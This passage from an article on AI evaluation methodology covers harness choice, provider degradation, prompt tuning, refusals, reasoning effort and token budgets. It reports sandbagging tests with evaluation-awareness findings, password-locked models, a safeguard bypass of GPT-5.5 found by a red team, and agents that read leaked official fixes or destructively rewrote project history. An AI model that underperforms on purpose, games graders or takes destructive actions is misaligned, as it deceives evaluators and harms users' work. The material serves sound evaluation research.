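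The evaluator should publish N and S alongside the SHS, because the SHS depends only on their ratio. If the Provider Adapter counts as a native harness, GPT-6.2 Astra's SHS on ARC-AGI-3 is 29.7 / 170.3, or about 0.17. GPT-5.5's SHS is almost the same, although its gap is only 8.5 points, compared with Astra's 29.7. The measure is also unstable at low scores. Kimi K2.6 solved five Harbor-Index tasks in Claude Code and seven in Terminus-2, which gives an SHS of about −0.17. If it had solved one more task in Claude Code and one fewer in Terminus-2, the SHS would have been zero.

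A model's sensitivity to the harness can also change with reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra's SHS on ARC-AGI-3 is about 0.22 at maximum effort and 0.70 at low effort. Each SHS value applies to a specific combination of model, benchmark, two harnesses and settings. It is a useful warning that a ranking may depend on the harness, but it can't be used to convert a standard score on one benchmark into a native score on another.

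### Model providers and degraded models

A developer usually runs its own closed model, though it may offer several interfaces to it. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, many companies may sell access to the same model. They can use different software and hardware, and some use quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and can make its answers worse. Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. (It says much the same about the harness, but there it is discussing agents.)

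The interface can affect scores even when the developer runs the model itself. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the OpenAI-style one that many evaluators use for every model. An evaluator who chooses the common interface for fairness may disable features that only some of the models need.

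To measure the effect of providers, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. It averaged four runs and retried failed requests up to three times before marking the answer wrong. Scores differed between providers for every model tested, and newer models suffered more than established ones. This is awkward for evaluators, who are under most pressure to publish when a model has just come out. Many of the faults left traces in the logs:

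| What the evaluator sees | Likely fault | Where Epoch AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | The provider limits how many requests it will take | GLM-4.6, on several providers reached through the reseller OpenRouter |
| Empty or unfinished answers below the token limit | A bug in the provider's software | AtlasCloud and Mancer, among others |
| Answers cut off too early despite a higher requested limit | The provider's real limit is lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras |
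| The same score at every level of reasoning effort | The effort setting never reaches the model | gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter |
| The same passage repeated until the limit | The model is stuck in a loop | Rare cases |

The score also depends on how the evaluator handles such errors. Epoch AI counted unresolved errors as wrong answers to show how much trouble providers cause, but for its regular results it normally makes sure that no errors remain. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results affected by persistent failures. Counting errors as wrong answers makes a badly served model look less capable, whereas the other two approaches mostly make it look slow to evaluate.

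Time limits can have the same effect. On Harbor-Index, 453 of the 1,476 trials ran out of time without an answer. The six lower-scoring models timed out in 36.7% of their trials and the top three in 18.7%. Slow providers may account for part of this gap, because all six lower-scoring models ran through OpenRouter, while the top three ran on their developers' own services. Weaker models may well also work less efficiently, and the harness contributed too, since native harnesses cut the timeout rate from 42% to 26% on matched tasks. A limit on tokens or steps would have been less affected by provider speed than a limit on minutes.

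The machine the agent works on also needs enough resources. If a sandbox has too little memory to compile a program, the operating system may kill the job, and the trial will look like a failure by the model. A model that runs many tests at once will hit the limit sooner than one that runs them one at a time, so identical machines may not affect all models equally. Epoch AI considers the effect of the environment moderate compared with that of the harness, and usually small unless something is broken or the agent can cheat. Infrastructure problems led OpenAI to leave out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in which their own software never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every trial would have timed out whatever the agent did.

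An evaluator can start checking whether a provider is serving a degraded model by running a benchmark on which the model already has a trustworthy score. The developer's own service is the obvious reference, and a public benchmark lets evaluators use it without sending private questions they may not want to share. The evaluator runs the benchmark through both the provider's and the developer's services with the same prompt and settings, then compares the share of failed requests, the length of the answers and the scores. Testing two levels of reasoning effort will show whether the setting has any effect. Repeating the check during a long evaluation can catch changes the provider makes along the way.

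A matching score is only weak evidence that a provider is serving a model correctly. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for a gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much, so a provider that lowered the score by three points could easily escape notice. Comparing the model's outputs with those of a correctly installed local copy can reveal quantization more directly, but the evaluator must know what software the provider runs and control the randomness of the output, which not all providers allow. For an important result on an open model, it may be safer for evaluators to run the model on their own machines, after checking that their installation reproduces a known score.

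## Tuning prompts and settings without overfitting the test

Even with a suitable harness and a reliable provider, a model can fail because of a confusing prompt or a badly chosen setting. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to fix such problems. A model looks less capable than it is if evaluators do too little of this. Too much adjustment on the test tasks themselves causes overfitting, which makes the model look more capable than it is because the changes suit those tasks and may not help with others.

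Both errors could occur in the login example. If the prompt doesn't tell the model to edit the file, the model may only describe the fix in its reply, and the trial will count as a failure. Adding the instruction solves this and would help with any other bug too. But suppose the evaluator notices that the model's patch rejects an empty password and still accepts a missing one, and adds a reminder to check for missing values. The score then rises only because the evaluator has given away part of the answer. Before keeping a change, an evaluator should ask whether it would help on tasks nobody has looked at yet.

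*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" if the claim is about what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the aim isn't always to find a model's upper limit, so elicitation also matters for claims about everyday performance.

### From exploration to the final run

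The Network recommends dividing the benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common. The evaluator first runs an exploratory set of two to five tasks by hand and reads everything the model writes, looking for obvious faults such as instructions that the harness cuts off or a tool that the model never manages to call. The AI Security Institute also tells its researchers to establish a baseline result from a simple setup so they can judge later changes against it.

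The tuning set usually contains 70 to 80% of the tasks. The evaluator uses it to test which instructions, answer formats, tools and settings, including reasoning effort, raise the score. A person or a language model can write the variations. The Institute's techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticize each other's work. The evaluator records each change, the reason for it and its effect, even if it made no difference. The Institute wants evaluators to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Outsiders can also see from these results how many alternatives the evaluator tried before choosing the final version.

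The evaluator then freezes the protocol by writing down the exact prompt, settings, harness version and scoring rule and making no further changes. After that, the evaluator runs the evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30% of the tasks, and reports the score. This should happen only once, though the protocol may include several trials per task. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt after a disappointing score and runs the evaluation set again, that set has become a second tuning set. The Network considers tuning on the tasks used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If a run crashes, the evaluator can repair the harness and rerun the affected trials, as long as the decision to do so doesn't depend on how well the model was doing.

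The Network offers its percentages only as a starting point and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. With a benchmark of 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final run. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error of the final score is about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to separate most leading models. With 5,000 tasks, the same percentages would put about 3,500 in the tuning set. A few hundred might be enough, leaving more than 4,000 for a much more precise final score. The 12 FrontierMath problems in the inference study by McFadyen and colleagues are too few to divide usefully. It would be better to tune on similar problems from elsewhere and keep all 12 for the final run.

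Dividing tasks at random doesn't always keep the tuning and test sets separate. If ten coding tasks come from the same project, a prompt tuned on seven of them may include details of the project that help with the other three. Putting all ten in the same set avoids this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators to explain how they defined each set and why the division suits the purpose of the evaluation.

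### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Evaluators who tune prompts need a separate evaluation set, even though changing a prompt doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the risk of overfitting comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt. The prompt with the highest score is likely to have had good luck on the tasks used to compare the prompts, which inflates its score.

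Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the true rate. The evaluator would pick a prompt that scored about 61%, but it would solve only about 50% of new tasks.

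The prompts' errors are correlated because all ten prompts are tested on the same 50 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Only luck that differs between prompts affects which one is chosen. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is 0.75, for example, the inflation is halved to about 5.5 points. If every prompt succeeded on exactly the same tasks, there would be no inflation, though the score could still be wrong because of the choice of tasks.

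The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks. If errors are independent, trying 100 prompts instead of ten would raise it from 11 points to about 18. Keeping ten prompts but using 500 tasks instead of 50 would cut it to about 3.

In practice, some prompts really are better than others. For that case, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average. Leaving aside errors that affect all the candidates equally, it is

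(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum for that number of candidates (1.54 for ten) and h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If σ is 10 points and h² is 0.5, the best of ten prompts will look about 15 points better than the average prompt but will really be about 8 points better. Tuning has worked, but the score makes it look almost twice as effective as it was.

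Testing many prompts and keeping the best can produce an apparent improvement by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) describes an experiment with CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The best of 36 prompts improved accuracy by 1.9 points on the group of comments where the model did worst. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best of 36 would have gained 2.7 points on average by chance.

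Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how choosing the best prompt affects scores. They used two automatic search methods to tune prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions they had used to choose it, the average score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

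But much of that gap isn't luck, because a good prompt should beat the reference, which is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. The weights are so even that a prompt scoring 10 points higher counts only about 10% more. They also report a fairer comparison, repeatedly choosing the best prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher.

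An error of less than a point can still reverse a close decision. At one of the tuning budgets, GLM-4's winning maths prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to choose it, compared with 25.5% for the default prompt. When one half of the questions was used to choose the prompt and the other half to score it, the average was 24.8%, which suggests that tuning hadn't helped. Repeated splitting is also useful for small benchmarks, because every question contributes to the final estimate. It works only if the evaluator fixes the shortlist of prompts beforehand and doesn't add to it after seeing the results.

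Ranking models adds another round of selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be inflated because models get there partly by luck. When an evaluator picks the best prompt for each model and then the best model on the same tasks, both choices favor lucky scores.

### What equal treatment means

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, and the AI Security Institute has found that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Suppose model A scores 62% with a short prompt and 55% with a detailed one, while model B scores 54% and 63%. An evaluator who uses the short prompt for both will find A clearly better, and one who uses the detailed prompt will find B clearly better. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, they score 62% and 63%, practically a tie.

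Using the same prompt for every model takes little work and is easy to reproduce, and it suits a buyer who plans to swap models without rewriting instructions. But the prompt can favour the model it was originally written for. The evaluator can reduce that risk by choosing several differently worded prompts in advance and averaging the results.

Equal tuning effort means giving each model the same opportunity to improve, such as 20 candidate prompts each, tested on the same tuning tasks, with the same rule for choosing the winner. Otherwise, the better-tuned model has an advantage, which grows if the evaluator skips the held-out set. In the earlier example with 50 tasks and independent errors, trying 30 prompts for model A and three for model B would inflate A's best score by about 14 points and B's by about 6. A would seem to be about 8 points ahead even if the models were equally good.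 A held-out set would remove that false lead, but not the disadvantage B has from less tuning.

It isn't obvious which kind of effort to equalize. Zhang and colleagues used token budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million per tuning run, and recommend deciding beforehand which budgets to compare. But a model that writes long answers will use up a token budget after fewer prompts. Equal spending likewise allows fewer prompts for a more expensive model, and equal staff time favours a model the staff already know well. For a ranking, the most practical choice may be to try an equal number of candidate prompts on each model and report the tokens used and money spent.

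An evaluator can also use each developer's recommended settings. This resembles what a well-informed customer would do, and it avoids penalizing a model for a setting its developer warns against. But developers have an interest in the result and may have chosen their recommendations by tuning on the same public benchmark. Some also give much more detailed advice than others. The evaluator could compare the recommended settings with alternatives on the tuning set. Publishing an untuned score next to the tuned one shows how much of a model's result depends on tuning.

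OpenAI recommends that comparisons between models use the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each system has its own optimized setup, evaluators should present the result as a comparison of systems. OpenAI also asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use it. Its suggestion to use Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers is less convincing, because a harness built by one competitor may not be neutral. GPT-5.5, for example, did much better on Harbor-Index in Codex than in Terminus-2.

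Equal treatment matters less when the question is whether one model crosses a safety threshold. The evaluator then needs to get as much out of the model as the attackers of concern could. If scores are still rising after all feasible elicitation, OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model's safeguards may lead it to refuse a task it could do. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 40%, and leaving them out gives 50%. Without refusals, the model might have solved anywhere from 40 to 60 of the 100 tasks. The 50% figure is right only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest.

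For a buyer, 40% is the useful number, because staff would run into the same refusals. For an estimate of dangerous capability, the evaluator should try to obtain a version of the model without the safeguards, or reword the prompts on the tuning set until refusals become rare. The Network acknowledges that there is no robust way to prevent unintended refusals. It recommends searching the logs for them with keywords or with a language model whose judgements people have checked on a sample. It also wants evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals compromised.

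If the claim is about safeguards, refusals are part of what the evaluator is measuring, and elicitation means finding the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute found a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that bypassed its safeguards for all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The Institute then used Codex to build a harness that applied this method automatically throughout long conversations. Testing with simple requests would have supported only a much weaker claim about the safeguards' strength.

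Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to detect because intentional wrong answers can look like genuine mistakes. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reasons to believe that high scores could block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model showed little sign of sandbagging, scoring 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the control samples. A model that recognizes such a test might behave differently if it believed the consequences were real.

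Researchers can study the problem by deliberately training models to hide abilities. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tested how well different elicitation techniques worked. Because the researchers knew which abilities were hidden, they could judge each technique, but this approach can't show how often ordinary models sandbag or whether they would hide an ability in the same way.

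An evaluator can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, or one that does much worse than its predecessor. These patterns can also have innocent causes, including a bad prompt. If the developer permits further training, training the model on a few correct solutions from the tuning set may bring out an ability that prompting did not. Access to the model's reasoning also helps. OpenAI has given this access to Apollo and another outside evaluator, METR, since GPT-5. Without it, Apollo would have seen only the near-perfect scores.

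## How reasoning effort and token budgets change scores

Extra reasoning makes every trial more expensive, whereas a better prompt costs little more to run than a worse one. Extra reasoning can raise a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models, but it can also leave the score unchanged or lower it.

### Effort settings, call caps and trial budgets

An effort setting only changes how much a model tends to write, so a model at low effort may still write a lot on a hard problem. A cap on a single call is a hard limit, and the provider cuts off the output when the model reaches it. The trial budget limits the total output across all calls in a trial. A model at high effort can reach either limit.

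The settings interact because an agent rereads its record at every step. Suppose a model fixes the login flaw in 20 steps, writing 3,000 tokens at each one. Each call stays well below a cap of 16,000 tokens, and the model writes 60,000 in total, but rereading the record adds another 570,000. If higher effort leads the model to do more checking and take 40 steps, it writes 120,000 tokens and rereads 2.34 million. The total counted against the trial budget rises from 630,000 to 2.46 million tokens, nearly four times as many for twice the steps.

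*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers produce different effort levels. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Qwen3's developers enforce a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 in training when it exceeded a token budget for a problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a penalty per token tied to a numerical effort value. Most of these methods shape how long the model works, but none guarantees that high effort will solve every problem that low effort solves.

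The effort setting may have little effect on easy tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two gpt-oss models at three effort levels on six kinds of short reasoning problem, including sums and syllogisms. On the sums, the models wrote about as much at low effort as at high. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit. That may be true of sums, which a model can finish before reaching the limit, but it doesn't hold generally. On the harder questions of *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's average reasoning rose from 472 tokens at low effort to 1,218 at medium and 3,287 at high. Sun and colleagues found that effort acted more like a multiplier, increasing the work even on tasks the model could already solve at its lowest setting.

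### Why "high" means different things

*CaveBench* also shows that effort labels aren't comparable across models. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1,786 reasoning tokens at low effort, more than GPT-6.1 Sol used at medium on the same questions. The gap can be wider at the highest settings. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "this" and "there", Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial at its maximum setting, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at extra-high.

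Some models accept a reasoning-effort label but run at a different level. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) found several cases while testing 14 models for *Argo-Bench*, a set of data-analysis tasks in a simulated company. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) documents a similar problem when the setting is left blank.

| Model | What the evaluator requests | Effort level that runs | Source |
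|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Medium | High | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Low or medium | High | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max | Extra-high | High | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Nothing | Medium | Moon |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Nothing | High | Moon |

An evaluator who left effort unset would therefore be comparing GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort with Claude Fable 5 at high. Effort and reasoning can also be separate settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to Opus 4.8 that specifies neither runs at high effort with extended reasoning off. Moon's test call returned no reasoning, which fits the documentation but doesn't confirm it, since a model may also skip reasoning on an easy question.

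*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 replaced a numerical reasoning budget with named levels. A request that still uses the number runs at the default level and returns no error message. Potash also found no effort control for Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, although Sun and colleagues ran the same model at three levels through another provider, Together AI.

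### When a limit cuts off the answer

Potash's study shows what can happen when a model reasons for longer than its output limit allows. Two copies of the same model play a guessing game. One sees up to 1,024 paragraphs from Wikipedia and has to identify a secret one by asking yes/no questions. The other sees only the secret paragraph and answers the questions. With 1,024 paragraphs, the questioner gets ten questions, which is just enough if each one halves the number of remaining paragraphs.

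At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash used between 30,000 and 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single call. Its output limit was 64,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so some answers were cut off. Potash's harness should have rejected these fragments, but it checked for the stop code "max_tokens" in lower case, while Google's service sends it in capitals, so the harness played the fragments as moves. One was the question "How many of those are there?", which has no yes/no answer. In two other cases, the harness took a number from an unfinished reply as the model's final guess.

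The fault affected 96 calls in 33 of the 68 games. Gemini lost all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs. After Potash fixed the check and reran the model at medium effort, it won six of the eight. Because both the check and the effort level changed, the rerun doesn't show how much the shorter reasoning helped, but the original score of zero clearly didn't measure the model's ability. Potash also notes that Gemini at medium effort beat some models running at high, and takes this as evidence against the view that more reasoning is better. This evidence is weak, since those were different models and the only high-effort run of Gemini was corrupted.

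Counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones makes this kind of fault easier to spot. Moon sorts every call into one of five outcomes: correct, wrong, no answer because of the output cap, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. With a cap of 64,000 tokens, none of the 360 calls in Moon's main experiment ran out of tokens, though some in earlier trials had.

Agents can run out of time or tool calls before they run out of tokens. In *AIChipBench* (2026), where agents design AI chips, 489 of 1,888 attempts hit a limit without submitting anything. Of these, 322 ran out of time, 105 used up their tool calls and only 62 reached the limit on output tokens, so raising the token limit alone would have helped few of them. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit was raised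 from 45 minutes to three hours, mostly because it could test its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

A spending cap in dollars penalizes expensive models. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, more than half of Claude Opus's runs ended early because they reached the cap. Opus 4.5 did poorly on small budgets but could get the best results of any model on large ones.

### What very large budgets add

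McFadyen and colleagues, whose June 2026 study supplied the settings for the login example, measured what happens when these limits are very loose. They tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, in which a language model grades medical advice against rubrics written by doctors. They also reanalysed earlier results, for a partly different set of models, from The Last Ones and 71 smaller hacking tasks.

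Each trial produces a result for every budget up to its limit. Let s be the best score that trial i reaches, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submission is correct and 0 otherwise. Let κ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The trial's credit at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 if it is false. The score-versus-budget curve is the average over all N trials:

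S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t).

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the login flaw. Three succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens, and one never does. The curve rises to 25% at 200,000 tokens, 50% at 900,000 and 75% at 6 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report 50%.

A curve defined this way can never fall, because a trial keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This makes little difference if the model is notified when it succeeds, because the trial then ends. But in the version without feedback, a user would have to work out which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores in that version dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro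 did not drop.

The next table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the highest level that published evaluations typically use. The figure after each ± appears to be the spread between models. The last column, which isn't from the study, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases varied widely.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
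|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only about a point, but the token budget grew by little more than a third. Relative to that increase, they rose faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. This rate is rough because it comes from a narrow range of budgets and depends on how the team converted a time limit into tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget not helping, since 625 times the usual budget added almost nothing to the score.

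The FrontierMath result is the least certain. With 12 problems, a gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 problems, and the spread is nearly as large. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models' training data may have included some of the public problems.

The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. *More compute, more capability*, a companion analysis from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from the largest published budgets. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would miss much more improvement than one who stops at those larger budgets.

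To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Score growth was measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counted as weak. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. All ten models tested on the smaller hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

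Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model passes the threshold by gaining only 0.3 points in the second half of its budget. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five trials of each, two late successes out of 500 trials are enough. On FrontierMath, one late success out of 60 gives a growth rate of 5.5. A curve may therefore count as "still rising" because of one or two lucky trials.

#### Reach, efficiency and reliability

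To find out why newer models got more from large token budgets, the team divided the models' progress into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two trials, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs on those tasks, and reliability is the share of trials in which it solves them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on only four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Efficiency is hard to compare because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, but the pattern was similar on just the tasks that every model could solve.

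#### Repeated submissions and parallel attempts

Letting models submit more than once raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without, and it had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks. Someone asking an expert-level question usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right, so the larger gain on the exam would be hard to get in practice.

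An evaluator can also divide the same budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with ten trials of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short trials did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and HealthBench (78% against 50%). They did only slightly better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum, because a short attempt on these tasks often ends before the model makes much progress. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget. The ten-trial scores apply in practice only if someone can pick out the successful attempt.

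All these results come from one simple harness, so a flat curve may mean only that this harness used the extra tokens poorly. The rule that stopped repetitive trials could also have affected the curves. A separate language model ended a trial when it judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent, and it may have been stricter on some subjects than on others.

### Time horizons depend on the token limit

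Some evaluators summarize progress with a time horizon, the length of task that an agent can finish. AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models in its analysis, this horizon rose from about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

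A token limit affects long tasks most. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum was roughly proportional to human working time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise too steeply for all of them to fit that relationship. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

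The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Two evaluators using different limits could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and disagree substantially about how quickly the danger is growing.

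The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In an earlier analysis, AISI put the longest task in this set at 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a machine, and AISI has checked the link with token use only in software and hacking.

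### When more reasoning doesn't help

Models that already do well gain little from more reasoning effort. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models choose the intended meaning of a word, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the small GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%. GPT-5.5 rose only from 95.0% to 95.6%, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. Larger gains can require many more output tokens. In *Exstill*, Wei et al. (2026) cite figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showing that raising its numerical effort setting from 25 to 100 improved its average on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

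Sun and colleagues looked at individual tasks as well as averages. They ran eight models at every effort level except the most expensive maximum settings. Two of the four benchmarks used a single call per attempt, with ten attempts at each of 30 AIME 2026 maths problems and four at each of the 198 GPQA Diamond science questions. The other two tested agents on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with one attempt per task at each effort level. The project cost about $14,000, including development.

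Accuracy usually rose with effort. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, went from 75.7% on AIME at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high. Kimi K3 was an exception on Terminal-Bench, where its score rose from 77.5% at low effort to 80.9% at high, then fell to 73.0% at maximum.

Raising the effort level increased costs even on tasks that a model solved at every level. On these tasks, a model's highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The number of calls nearly doubled, and almost half of the extra cost was for input, as in the login example. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

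Higher effort also changed what the agents did. They spent more time checking their work, but the checks were sometimes irrelevant or harmful. In one task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the grader required, while a lower-effort run passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the extra effort went into looking up the official fixes, which were still in the project files. GPT-5.6-sol read the relevant fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. With the fixes available, it scored about 16 points higher at extra-high effort than at low. After the researchers removed the fixes and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels.

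#### How much of the reversal is chance?

Models often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but only 73 at extra-high effort, because it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before.

Chance alone could easily produce this. If effort made no difference and the model had probability p of solving a given task on each run, it would solve the task the first time and fail the second with probability p(1 − p). Adding these probabilities across the benchmark gives the expected number of lost tasks, which equals the expected number gained. Suppose the model always solved 63 of the 89 tasks and had an even chance on each of the other 26. It would solve 76 on average, and two runs at the same effort level would differ on an average of 13 tasks, with equal numbers gained and lost on average.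 This mix of tasks is invented, but 13 tasks also changed in the real comparison. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

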